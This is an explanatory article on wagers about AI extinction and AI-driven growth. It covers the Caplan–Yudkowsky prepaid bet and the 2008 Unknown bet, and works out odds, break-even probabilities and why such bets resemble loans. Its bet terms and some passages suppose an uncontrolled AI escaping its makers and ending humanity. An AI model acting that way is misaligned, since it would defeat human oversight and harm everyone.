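# Betting on AI doom and AI capabilities: how the wagers work and what they show

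## Why economists bet on arguments, and why extinction breaks an ordinary bet

People who disagree about the future of artificial intelligence sometimes bet on it publicly. Most of these bets are for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, between two people who have read each other's work, though one from August 2026 is for $300,000. Some are about what AI systems will be able to do, some are about economic growth, and a few are about AI doom, meaning that AI outside human control drives humanity extinct. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, has made many of the best-known ones, usually predicting that nothing dramatic will happen. An ordinary bet on doom has an obvious problem, because anyone who correctly predicted extinction would not be alive to collect.

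### The custom of betting on beliefs

The model for economists' bets on arguments is a 1980 wager between the economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would make raw materials cheaper, and the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who thought population growth would make them more expensive. According to Marketplace (2025), they bet on whether the inflation-adjusted prices of five metals would rise or fall over ten years. All five fell, and Ehrlich wrote Simon a cheque for $576.07, according to The San Diego Union-Tribune. Economists have since argued over how much of Simon's win was luck.

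Caplan made this a rule of conduct. In Econlib's *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), modeled on the Night's Watch oath from *Game of Thrones*, he promises that when someone challenges his words, he will bet on them, refine them or take them back. He also promises to state any reservations when he makes a bet, never after losing it. The oath ends with an exception in case something in it is wrong, which Caplan gives a 3% probability.

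The slogan came from another economist, Alex Tabarrok. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, the forecaster Nate Silver, then writing for the New York Times, offered to bet one of his critics, and the paper's public editor thought this unseemly in a journalist. Tabarrok's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012) argued that willingness to bet signals honest belief, because a bet costs a bullshitter more than it costs someone who means what he says. It also proposed a test of whether a forecaster believes his own odds. Silver's model gave Obama odds of between 3 and 4 to 1, so Silver should have been willing to take either side of a modest bet at those odds, with a coin toss deciding which side he got.

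In *Bets and Beliefs*, a later post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok claimed that people also think harder and say more exactly what they mean when they may have to bet. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen is unpersuaded. He thinks these small bets mostly express pride, much like supporting a sports team, and that how people spend their money and time reveals more about what they really believe. He has also worried that a duty to bet would tax ideas. Caplan replies in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker then refuses to back down after constructive criticism.

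Cowen seems right that $100 can't matter much to a professor, and Tabarrok grants that bets do not always reveal beliefs. He cites the economist Noah Smith, who made two bets that together guaranteed he would not lose. Refusing a bet is also poor evidence of what someone believes. An Econlib contributor complains that people read every refusal as insincerity, when there are plenty of other reasons to decline. It is harder to dispute that betting makes disagreements more precise, because two people must agree on what they disagree about before they can bet, whatever the stakes.

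### What Caplan and Yudkowsky believe

Caplan's most prominent opponent on doom is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI. He wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares, and the title is a fair summary of his view of superhuman AI. Caplan called the worry fanciful in 2017, when he announced their bet on it, and was still scoffing at it in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He also doubts broader claims about AI. In *AI Bet!*, in early 2023, he estimated that 95% or more of new technologies have grossly overpromised and underdelivered. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he expects AI to resemble electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

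In a bet on doom, Caplan is the optimist because he expects humanity to survive, and Yudkowsky is the pessimist. These labels apply only to the question of survival. Pessimists about doom usually have enormous confidence in what AI can do.

### Odds, implied probability and resolution criteria

The $300,000 wager is a simple example of how odds relate to belief. In August 2026 the economist Benjamin Moll agreed to bet against the philosopher William MacAskill, with two more people on MacAskill's side and one on Moll's, on whether AI would soon bring explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill stakes $10,000 that it will and Moll stakes $40,000 that it won't, which gives odds of 4:1.

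Let *p* be the probability of explosive growth. For each dollar staked, MacAskill's side gains four dollars with probability *p* and loses one dollar with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected gain is

4*p* − (1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 1.

This is zero when *p* is one fifth. That 20% is the implied probability, at which the stated odds would be fair, ignoring interest and any doubt about whether the loser will pay. At odds of *k* to 1, the implied probability is 1/(*k* + 1).

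Bets happen because both sides can expect to profit. Someone who gives explosive growth a 30% chance expects to gain 50 cents for each dollar staked on MacAskill's side. Someone who gives it a 5% chance expects to gain 75 cents for every four dollars staked on Moll's side. If both men care about the money, an onlooker can infer that MacAskill's probability is above 20% and Moll's is below it, but not by how much. In Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), Tabarrok judged that neither side was bullshitting and said he would side with Moll.

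Odds are no use until both sides agree on what counts as winning. The written rules that decide this are called the resolution criteria, and most of the work of setting up a bet goes into them. Two people could argue endlessly over what "explosive growth" means, so Moll and MacAskill replaced it with a number. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US output per person is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier. They chose the highest level, rather than the level a year before, because an economy recovering from a deep recession can grow very fast for a few quarters without help from AI, and neither man wanted to bet on that.

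Caplan describes his disagreement with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in a few readable sentences, then calls that description "vague poetry" and turns to the literal wording of their bet. The economist Arnold Kling, in *AI and the Economy*, quotes the writer Freddie deBoer making a similar point. DeBoer, an AI sceptic, offered to bet that the economy would stay basically normal until February 2029. He chose measures such as unemployment and output because terms like "the Singularity" have no scientific definition and let people change what counts as being right.

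### Three kinds of AI bet

Bets about AI fall into three kinds, according to what would settle them: human extinction, something an AI system can or cannot do, or a change in the economy.

Extinction bets are few. Caplan's bet with Yudkowsky is the original, and in April 2026 Caplan made another on the same terms with Greg Colbourn, who also fears that AI will soon end the world. Colbourn also has a €10,000 bet with Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal-welfare causes. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn estimates that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people in all areas) is at most five years away and that the chance of doom once it arrives is about 90%. Grilo guesses that the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade is one in ten million.

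Bets on AI's abilities are settled by a test. Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who then researched AI trends at the institute Epoch AI, that no AI would earn an A on at least five of six of Caplan's midterm exams by January 2029. Economic bets are settled by statistics, or by someone's judgment of them. Moll's wager and Caplan's wager with Karnofsky are both economic. Karnofsky wins if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level, or at most half of it.

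Moll thinks a person can lose a bet on AI's abilities without losing the argument about economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (September 2026), Moll and Imas say that the explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but that growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They offer 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. Caplan also treats the two questions separately in *Explosive Growth Bet*. He concedes that Barnett will probably beat him over the exams, but still wants to bet against Barnett's forecast of a huge rise in world output.

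Confidence in AI's abilities doesn't show how much someone fears extinction. Cowen has been challenging people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) writes in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that the investment advice he has received from such people was mostly bullish, such as "buy Nvidia", and that it paid off well. But buying shares in a chip company is a bet that AI will be powerful and profitable for a while, and it earns worriers and enthusiasts the same return.

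### Why an ordinary bet on extinction fails

In an ordinary bet, nobody pays until the outcome is known. Suppose an optimist and a pessimist bet on doom at the growth bet's 4:1 odds. The pessimist stakes $1,000 that AI will wipe out humanity before 2034, and the optimist stakes $4,000 that it won't. Each of them can be right or wrong, which gives four cases.

| | Humanity survives to 2034 | AI wipes out humanity first |
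|---|---|---|
| **Optimist** | Right: collects $1,000 | Wrong: owes $4,000 and pays nothing |
| **Pessimist** | Wrong: pays $1,000 | Right: wins $4,000 and receives nothing |

Money changes hands only in the left-hand column, where the pessimist pays the optimist. If *p* is now the probability of doom, the pessimist's expected result is *p* × 0 − (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is a loss unless doom is certain. A pessimist who thinks doom 90% likely would expect to gain $3,500 if the bet could pay out, but since it can't, they expect to lose $100. Better odds don't help, because the pessimist never receives the money the optimist promises.

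The bet is equally poor evidence of what the optimist believes. The optimist expects to gain (1 − *p*) × $1,000, which is positive for anyone less than certain of doom. Even a person who privately gave humanity a one-in-ten chance would do well to take the optimist's side. If people were offered either side at odds matching their own beliefs, as in Tabarrok's test, all of them should pick the optimist's. Their choice is therefore no evidence of what they believe, and neither is a pessimist's refusal to bet, because the bet penalizes pessimists whether or not they are sincere.

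The pessimist can't collect on an extinction bet even if, as Cowen suggests, the real stake is the pride of being right and not the money. If humanity survives, the optimist wins publicly and the pessimist is publicly embarrassed, but if humanity dies out, nobody is left to credit the pessimist.

Other bets have ways to handle a death. If Caplan or Barnett dies before the exam bet is over, Caplan's heirs keep the stake. In the bet with Karnofsky, a death cancels the stakes, but a backup judge still names a winner. Any winnings of MacAskill's go to a charity. All of these arrangements require somebody to survive. Before the wager over metals, Ehrlich had written that he would bet at even odds that England would not exist in the year 2000, and Simon offered to accept. Both were American professors, so they could have settled that bet even if England had ceased to exist.

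People sometimes concede a bet and pay before its end date. Simon lost a later bet on the price of timber and paid in 1997, about four years early, because he no longer expected to win. A pessimist about AI can't count on early payment, because the catastrophe would have to unfold slowly enough for the optimist to recognise it and still have the time and inclination to pay.

Bets on AI abilities and on the economy have this fault only in part. Both parties to an exam bet will normally be alive to settle it once the exam is marked. Karnofsky could win his bet because world output had halved, and the $5,000 he collected might then buy little he wanted. If AI killed everyone before 2034 without first producing a quarter of 15% growth, Moll's side would win the growth bet, but nobody would be alive to collect. Anyone who takes MacAskill's side is therefore betting that the boom comes before any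 extinction. These bets still work in most outcomes, whereas in a bet on doom the outcome in dispute is the one that makes the payment worthless.

The pessimist needs the money while it can still be spent. *Betting on bad futures* describes the obvious arrangement, in which the person who expects the world to end gets the money at the start and repays it, with interest and a penalty for being wrong, if the world still exists on the agreed date.

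## Paying the pessimist first: the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

That arrangement comes from a 2012 Econlib blog post by Garett Jones, a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason University. Jones asked how prophets of doom could profit from their confidence, whether they expected the world to end that year, the US government to default or hostile machines to take over. He suggested that the prophet get $1 today from somebody who disagrees. If disaster comes within a dozen years, the prophet keeps the dollar. Otherwise, he pays back the normal return on a dollar, plus a little extra. Jones thought $2 should be plenty with collateral, and maybe $4 without it.

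Jones called this an "uninsurance policy". The prophet collects the premium at the start and pays out only if things turn out fine, rather than when something goes wrong. Lloyd's already sells policies on happy events, such as a hole-in-one. The buyer of Jones's policy is fairly sure that the world will survive, so to them it is much like any other investment, and the prophet only has to offer about the normal return.

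Doubling a dollar in 12 years takes a return of about 6% a year, and quadrupling it takes about 12%. The difference is Jones's rough guess at the extra interest people would charge a prophet they didn't trust to repay. He thought trust was the hard part of the scheme.

The idea was probably not new. One of Jones's readers guessed that it was economics folklore, and another asked how it compared with a 2007 proposal by Yudkowsky, in which two people who expect catastrophe at different dates trade gold. Whoever expects it sooner receives an ounce a year until their date passes, and then pays back two ounces a year.

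In 2012, Yudkowsky also took the pessimist's side of a bet resembling Jones's policy. LessWrong's *bets registry*, a list of wagers between members of the forum that Yudkowsky founded, records his bet with a user called MixedNuts for $100 in 2012 against $200 in 2112, adjusted for inflation. Yudkowsky's side owes the $200 if the Earth still exists in its current form, most people have not been uploaded to computers, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all still exist. He would therefore win if the century went wonderfully, as well as if it ended in extinction. The bet with Caplan five years later kept the $100 and the $200, but cut the period to 13 years and made AI doom the only way for Yudkowsky to win.

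### The terms of the 2017 bet

Caplan and Yudkowsky's wager is a prepaid bet, in which the optimist pays first, as in Jones's scheme. Caplan published the terms in January 2017, in Yudkowsky's wording, after sending him $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, GMT. If the US government abandons or corrupts its consumer price index, the two men will agree on another measure or ask a third party, so that Caplan still receives twice the real value of what he paid.

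Most of the remaining terms concern what counts as the end of the world. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still alive on the surface of the Earth, even if AI has killed billions of people. One of his readers, Mark Bahner, thought Yudkowsky was giving away money, because even a nuclear war started by machines wouldn't kill everyone.

Yudkowsky wins only if no biological humans are left on the Earth's surface and an AI outside human control is diverting the vast bulk of humanity's "cosmic resource endowment" to things of little humane value. The endowment means everything in the universe that humanity might one day have put to use, and Yudkowsky wrote that its loss was what he actually cared about. If everyone had happily moved their minds into computers, for example, there would be no biological humans on the Earth's surface, but nobody would have squandered the endowment, so Caplan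 would win. If a case is unclear, a third party acceptable to both men decides it, based mainly on what has happened to the endowment.

Caplan also wins if a human who wanted to end the world in a specific way used an AI they controlled to do it. He doesn't win if somebody built an AI and turned it loose because they thought it was a great idea. The distinction limits the bet to AI that nobody controls, which is the danger Yudkowsky was warning about, but it is very unlikely to affect who gets the money. If the person controlling the AI survived on Earth in biological form, Caplan would win anyway, and if everyone died, nobody could pay him. Nobody could pay him after an asteroid or a plague killed everyone without any help from AI, either. Caplan said he would happily have offered the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

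Another clause covers the possibility that appearances are deceptive. When the money was due, somebody who has thought a lot about superhuman AI could argue that an AI had already won and was hiding it, or that everyone was living in a simulation, and no observation could refute this. Yudkowsky therefore agreed in advance that the world counts as not having ended if people still appear to be running around on the Earth's surface and nobody definitely knows of anything like artificial general intelligence having happened.

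The terms also cover the ordinary death of either man. If Caplan dies, Yudkowsky owes the money to whoever has the most credible claim to be Caplan's heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, provided they inherited more than $200 of value from him. Without the second rule, the debt could end with the pessimist's death, so his willingness to bet would partly reflect how long he expected to live.

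### What the pessimist has to believe

The pessimist's side of the bet is worth taking if he thinks doom is likely enough. Let *S* be the sum he receives now, *R* the sum he repays after *T* years if the world survives, and *p* his probability of doom before then. His probability of having to repay is then 1 − *p*.

Money due later is a smaller burden than money due now, because he can invest in the meantime. Let *r* be his real discount rate, meaning the yearly rate, after inflation, at which he trades money later for money now. For someone with savings, it might be the return on them. Repaying *R* after *T* years is then equivalent to paying *R*/(1 + *r*)^*T* today, so the bet is worth

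*S* − (1 − *p*) × *R*/(1 + *r*)^*T*.

This is zero when

*p* = 1 − (*S*/*R*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

That is the break-even probability. Anyone who cares only about the money and thinks doom is more likely than this should take the pessimist's side. The discount rate has to be the one they would use if they were sure of surviving, because *p* already accounts for the chance that they won't.

In the 2017 bet, *S* is $100, *R* is $200 and *T* is 13. The table gives the result for several discount rates.

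| Real discount rate | What $100 grows to in 13 years | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

At an interest rate of zero, Yudkowsky stands to gain or lose $100, so he breaks even if the probability of doom is 50%. Higher rates lower that figure quickly. At 2%, he could invest Caplan's $100, have $129 by 2030, and need only another $71 to repay the debt. At 5.5%, the investment would cover the whole repayment, so he could accept the bet without believing in doom at all.

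The length of a prepaid bet therefore matters as much as its odds. MixedNuts offered the same $100 for $200, but over a century, in which $100 would grow to $724 at 2% a year. Yudkowsky's side could repay the $200 and keep more than $500 even if no catastrophe occurred. The same formula shows the effect of distrust in Jones's scheme. If a prophet's money would otherwise earn 4% a year, he should accept the $2 repayment if he thinks disaster is at least 20% likely. If he has no collateral and must promise $4, that threshold rises to 60%.

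These sums assume that the pessimist spends the money before the world ends. If Yudkowsky banked the $100 until 2030 and the world then ended, he would have got nothing out of it. If the world survived, he would be $71 short of what he owed, assuming a 2% return. When Caplan repeated the bet with Colbourn in 2026, he said that paying first gives the pessimist "extra spending money during the Last Days".

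### Why the optimist's fear of doom drops out

The optimist's calculation is very different. Suppose Caplan would otherwise have invested his $100 at a real return of *i* a year, and let *q* be his own probability of doom before 2030. If the world survives, the bet pays him $200 and the investment would have paid him $100 × (1 + *i*)^13. If the world ends, he gets nothing from either. He should therefore prefer the bet if

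(1 − *q*) × $200 > (1 − *q*) × $100 × (1 + *i*)^13.

The chance of survival, 1 − *q*, is on both sides and cancels out. The decision then depends only on whether $100 invested elsewhere would have more than doubled by 2030, which takes a return of about 5.5% a year. An optimist who secretly thought doom was 60% likely would make the same decision as one who thought it impossible, because doom would wipe out his other investments too.

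This assumes Caplan would otherwise have saved the money. If he would have spent the $100 on a good dinner, he'd be giving up something he could enjoy now for a payment that doom might cancel, and *q* would matter again. But he is a tenured professor making a $100 bet, so it is reasonable to think of the money as coming out of his savings.

Caplan recognized this at the time, writing that he saw the wager primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could get the same $200 without betting. He thought rates were highly unlikely to go that high, though vastly more likely to do so than Yudkowsky's doomsday was to happen. In the data that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used to study what interest rates imply about advanced AI, real rates have never gone above 5%. If Yudkowsky repays him, Caplan will have earned a real return of more than 5% a year for 13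 years. In the comments on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan.

So Caplan's acceptance is almost no evidence of how likely he thinks doom is. He has often stated his view forcefully, but he could have made the same bet while privately terrified. If the terms are evidence of anyone's belief about doom, it must be Yudkowsky's.

### Why Yudkowsky took the bet

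On the day the bet was announced, Yudkowsky explained why nobody should take its formula at face value. Read that way, the formula implies that he thought AI had at least a 35% chance of ending the world by 2030, if he discounted money at 2% a year.

In a comment under Caplan's post, Yudkowsky said that he had made two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 and lost both. He had bet that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, would not beat the champion Lee Sedol, and that Donald Trump would not become president. Both times he agreed with the superforecasters, people picked out for their unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. Caplan, meanwhile, kept winning. Yudkowsky was particularly impressed that Caplan had won a bet that Trump would not concede the election by the Saturday.

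Yudkowsky bet Caplan that AI would destroy the world by 2030, hoping to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets and his own record of losing them. If the pattern held, the world would be safe until then. He required Caplan's announcement of the bet to mention this plan and to say that Yudkowsky strongly preferred the world not to be destroyed.

Yudkowsky stressed that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030, but he allowed that people might draw some conclusion from the date. When he jokingly imagined what to ask of Caplan's luck, his gut feeling was that a world lasting until 2030 was the most he could reasonably request. This is some evidence that he expected serious danger fairly soon, but far from enough to infer a probability.

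Another of Caplan's readers, Kevin Dick, took the joke half seriously. He guessed that Yudkowsky saw a tiny chance that Caplan's winning streak really did affect events, which would make $100 a cheap insurance policy for the human race. If so, the bet would be even less informative about doom, because people insure their houses without expecting them to burn down, and even a tiny chance of helping to save everyone might be worth $100.

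The money was also too small to outweigh the other reasons for betting. Suppose the joke, the publicity for his cause and the pleasure of dealing with Caplan were together worth *B* dollars to Yudkowsky. The break-even probability would then be

*p* = 1 − ((*S* + *B*)/*R*)(1 + *r*)^*T*.

At a 2% discount rate, this falls to zero when *B* is about $55. Yudkowsky has spent much of his adult life trying to get people to take this danger seriously, and a public bet on it with a well-known economist could easily have been worth $55 to him. If it was, he could have taken the bet while thinking doom by 2030 was very unlikely. A stake of $100,000 would make these side benefits much less important, but nobody has bet that much on doom with him.

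Caplan was thinking about interest rates, and Yudkowsky was making a joke that he half hoped would work, so neither saw the bet mainly as a way to state a probability of doom. The $100 and $200 amounts set a break-even probability for a pessimist who cares only about money, which may not describe Yudkowsky well.

### A 2008 bet with an extra condition

Yudkowsky had already accepted money on similar terms a little over eight years earlier. In late 2008, a commenter calling himself Unknown replied to Yudkowsky's *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc.*, a blog post defending his prediction that AI might go from below human level to far above it in less than a week. Unknown predicted that somebody would build a superintelligent AI without paying any attention to "Friendliness", Yudkowsky's word for building an AI so that it is safe for humanity, and that the world would not end. He added that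 it would be interesting to hear Yudkowsky's excuses. Yudkowsky asked whether money would be worth anything to Unknown in that situation. If so, he said, he would gladly take $10 right away and pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true.

Unknown sent the $10, along with a way to prove later that he had sent it. He admitted that Yudkowsky's willingness to bet had moved him very slightly towards Yudkowsky's view.

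In the 2017 bet, Yudkowsky pays if the world survives. In the 2008 bet, he pays only if the world survives and somebody has also built the dangerous kind of AI. That leaves three possible futures:

- Nobody builds such an AI, and Yudkowsky keeps the $10.
- Somebody builds one and it ends the world, and Yudkowsky keeps the $10 for as long as he lasts.
- Somebody builds one and humanity survives, and Yudkowsky owes $1,000.

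Let *a* be the probability that such an AI ever arrives, and *d* the probability that it ends the world if it does. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to pay *a*(1 − *d*) × $1,000, so he comes out ahead if *a*(1 − *d*) is below 1%. If he is sure that somebody will eventually build unfriendly superintelligence, he has to be more than 99% confident that it will end the world. If he thinks there is only a 10% chance of anybody building it, he has to be more than 90% confident.

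The bet has no end date, which also slightly lowers the confidence he needed to accept it. If the AI arrived 30 years after the bet, a 2% discount rate would shrink the $1,000 to about $550 in 2008 terms, and he could accept with about 98% confidence. That is still extreme confidence, and Yudkowsky proposed the odds himself. But $10 is even less money than $100, and he probably enjoyed answering a heckler, so the odds may overstate how confident he was.

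The extra condition separates how dangerous AI is from how soon it will come. Caplan's bet combines the two, because Yudkowsky loses if the fatal AI arrives in 2031. David Condon, another commenter in 2017, expected Caplan to win for roughly this reason. He found doom plausible, but didn't think the technology was likely to arrive before 2030. Suppose somebody gave unfriendly superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving by 2030, was certain that it would arrive eventually, and was 99.5% sure that it would kill everyone. Their probability of doom by 2030 would be about 20%, so they should have turned down Caplan's terms at a 2% discount rate. But they should have accepted the 2008 terms, because they would expect to pay only $5 in return for their $10.

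The condition also makes the optimist's side more informative. Caplan's estimate of the chance of doom didn't affect whether his bet was worth taking, because it pays in every future where money still has value. Unknown, however, loses $10 he could still have spent if nobody builds the AI. Suppose he thinks there is an even chance that somebody builds it. If he is sure that it would be harmless, he collects $1,000 in half of the futures where humanity survives. If he thinks it is 99% likely to be fatal, he collects in only about 1% of them and on average gets back only about $10, with no interest, so he would do better to keep the money. Taking the bet is therefore some evidence that he didn't think unfriendly AI was almost certain to be fatal, whereas Caplan's bet gives no such evidence about Caplan.

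By 2017, Unknown was quite certain that the world would not be destroyed. Commenting on Caplan's announcement under the name "entirelyuseless", he wrote that the main question in his own bet was whether anybody would ever build such a superintelligence.

Settling the 2008 bet would be much harder than settling Caplan's. LessWrong's registry lists it under "Bets decided eventually" and uses Unknown's taunt as the wording, including the remark about excuses. In the original thread, Unknown suggested that the AI should be clearly more intelligent than any human, and that the world should count as having survived if it still existed a week later. Another reader wondered how Unknown could ever prove that the designers had paid no attention to Friendliness.

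That question has since become more awkward. By 2017, Unknown was describing the condition as the creation of "nonaligned" superintelligence, an easier condition to meet. If an AI's makers tried hard to make it safe and failed, it would count as nonaligned even though they had paid attention to Friendliness. The leading AI companies all now do some safety research. If one of them builds a superintelligence that escapes its control and humanity survives anyway, Unknown will have been right about what he cared about, but Yudkowsky could still refuse to pay because of the literal wording.

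## Telling a belief in doom apart from a wish for a loan

Someone who takes $100 today and promises to repay $200 in 2030 may expect the world to end, or may only want a loan. Yudkowsky ran into this problem in 2007, ten years before he bet with Caplan. He had seen another online poll about when superhuman AI would arrive. He thought such polls were worthless and hoped a market might be slightly less so. But a contract that pays only if the market has ceased to exist is hard to sell, so he devised the gold trade that one of Jones's readers later recalled.

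In his example, somebody who expects gold to become worthless in 2030 pays an ounce a year from 2010 to 2020 to somebody who expects it to become worthless in 2020, and then receives two ounces a year until 2030. Yudkowsky conceded that the market wouldn't show which kind of apocalypse traders expected, but he thought somebody could ask them. If the market's date stayed around 2080, he planned to take as much of the "free money" as he dared.

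Robin Hanson, an economist and a colleague of Caplan's at George Mason, replied that bets like this would only recover interest rates. Interest rates depend both on how much people want things now rather than later and on whether they expect to have to keep their promises to pay, and Hanson thought it very hard to separate the two. In the gold trade, for example, the early pessimist must repay each ounce with two ounces exactly ten years later, so the contract amounts to ten loans of one ounce, each at about 7.2% a year. A person who expects gold to keep its value forever should still sign it if they badly want gold now. Another reader gave the example of an old hedonist with no interest in his heirs, who would sign because he expected to die before repayment was due.

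Yudkowsky first answered that a market full of people thinking about superhuman AI might settle on a different interest rate from the usual one. Hanson doubted that the traders would think about AI in particular, since they would think about whatever helped them estimate prices. A different rate would also attract savers with no opinion about AI. If apocalypse traders paid 10% a year while savers elsewhere earned 4%, these outsiders would lend to them until the rates differed only by an allowance for the risk of default. Yudkowsky later added a note to his proposal saying that Hanson had shown why it wouldn't work, and told his past self to "accept it and move on".

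### Why a bank loan is already a bet on doom

Hanson's objection also applies to the 2017 bet. Commenting on Caplan (2017), Scott Sumner asked, "If the world ends, do I have to pay back my mortgage?" Nobody would have to, so every borrower already has the pessimist's side of a prepaid bet.

Suppose Caplan offers a pessimist *S* dollars now in exchange for *R* dollars in *T* years. A bank will also lend her *S* dollars for *T* years at a real interest rate of *b* a year, with nothing due until the end.

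| | Today | If humanity survives | If AI wipes out humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prepaid bet** | Receives *S* | Pays *R* | Pays nothing |
| **Bank loan** | Receives *S* | Pays *S*(1 + *b*)^*T* | Pays nothing |

The two arrangements differ only if humanity survives. If her probability of doom is *p*, the bet saves her, on average,

(1 − *p*) × [*S*(1 + *b*)^*T* − *R*].

Her belief in doom can make this number larger or smaller, but it can't turn a saving into a loss. Whether she thinks doom is 1% or 90% likely, she should prefer the bet only if Caplan charges less than the bank. The earlier break-even probability came from comparing the bet with doing nothing, so it applies only to a pessimist who has no cheaper way to borrow.

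The iter.ca blog post *Loans are bets on doom* reaches the same result by changing the bet in steps. It starts with an ordinary bet, which can't pay the pessimist, and moves the pessimist's payment to the start. The bet becomes $100 now for $200 in ten years, which is a balloon loan at 7.18% with all the interest due at the end. The post suggests that someone who expects the world to end soon might look for a mortgage of this kind.

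In 2022 a LessWrong user put Caplan's terms through a loan calculator and concluded that Yudkowsky had got a long-term loan at a somewhat favorable rate. At the calculator's default rate of 6%, $100 grows to $213.29 in 13 years, while Yudkowsky would owe Caplan only $200. But the $213.29 is in 2030 dollars, while the $200 is in 2017 dollars and rises with inflation. If prices rose by 2% a year, Yudkowsky would owe Caplan about $259. The bank loan would be cheaper at any average inflation rate above about 0.5%, and US inflation since 2017 has been well above that. However, hardly any bank would lend somebody $100 at 6% for 13 years without security or monthly payments, so this comparison makes borrowing from a bank look better than it is.

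The same user suggested fixing the bet by raising the repayment to $400. If a bank loan would also require repaying about $200, the true stake would be the remaining $200 or so, which is odds of 2:1 on the original $100. The user withdrew the suggestion because a pessimist who can borrow at 6% has no reason to pay Caplan 11%, however sure of doom she is. When the user emailed Caplan about the loan problem, he replied that he already knew about it and that these were the best odds he could get.

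Banks limit how much they lend, though. Vasco Grilo made this point while offering to bet up to $10,000 against AI arriving soon, in the comments on *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others in which misaligned superintelligence emerges by the end of 2027. He advised pessimists to take bank loans until another one would no longer be worth having, and then take his bet as well if it was still attractive. He is right, so the bet can be informative about the beliefs of someone who has already used up her cheaper credit.

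### What the terms can still reveal

Greg Colbourn's bet with Caplan in April 2026 is a better case than Yudkowsky's. Caplan paid him $250, and Colbourn owes $500 plus inflation if the world is still here on January 1, 2030. Caplan called these the same terms as in 2017, but the money now doubles in less than four years instead of 13, which raises the real interest rate from 5.5% to about 20.6% a year. Even if his savings earned 5.5%, Colbourn would need to put the chance of doom by 2030 at 39% or more to expect to break even.

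A rate far above the market suggests something unusual about the borrower, but not necessarily a belief in doom. Many people pay more than 20% on a credit card because they are short of cash or impatient. In the discussion of Colbourn's earlier bet with Grilo, under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, Colbourn said his main motive was to signal how serious he was. He added that the loans open to him, such as those from the cryptocurrency lender Aave, might not be much cheaper.

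Signaling is a good reason to make a public bet. Sumner thought it was the best defense of Caplan's bet, since two prominent intellectuals were going on record. Without the public debate, he saw only a loan. But someone can pay extra to look sincere at almost any level of belief, especially for $250. Silas Barta, another of Caplan's readers, mocked the idea of proving one's sincerity on the most important issues of the day with trivial sums.

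A pessimist's refusal to borrow is evidence against a belief in doom, but only if she refuses every loan available to her. Turning down Caplan's offer is no evidence if she has a cheaper mortgage. But suppose her savings earn 2% a year and she turns down a ten-year loan at 4%, both after inflation. If she cares only about the money, she must think there is less than about an 18% chance that doom will cancel the debt. A full list of her debts would therefore be better evidence of her beliefs than a single bet.

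### Caplan's charge, and the pessimists' replies

When Caplan announced his bet with Colbourn, he wrote that he had never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2007 proposal had already wondered whether people who expected the world to end by 2030 really saved less for retirement.

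Some people who expect AI doom have moved spending forward, as Caplan's argument requires, though not massively. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has stopped saving for retirement and thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left. Kokotajlo has said that his expectations about AI are why his family hasn't paid off its student loans, and why he financed a car over as long a period as possible instead of paying cash.

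The most common defense is that money is not much use to a pessimist. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* that living as though there were no tomorrow is fun for a day, a week or a month, and then feels empty. Each extra dollar spent in a hurry buys less enjoyment than the last, which limits how much anyone should want to borrow.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum worked through an example. Alice has $5 million in savings and future earnings and plans to spend $100,000 a year for 50 years. Her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, so each doubling adds the same amount. She then learns that there is a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If she can borrow at no interest, her best plan is to spend $182,000 a year for those five years and $91,000 a year afterwards if she survives. The table repeats the calculation for other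 probabilities. The last column shows how much her spending would have to rise in every year of the old plan to satisfy her as much as the new plan does.

| Chance of doom in five years | Yearly spending before | Yearly spending after, if she survives | Gain from changing plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $110,000 | $99,000 | less than 0.1% |
| 50% | $182,000 | $91,000 | 3% |
| 80% | $357,000 | $71,000 | 27% |
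| 90% | $526,000 | $53,000 | 77% |

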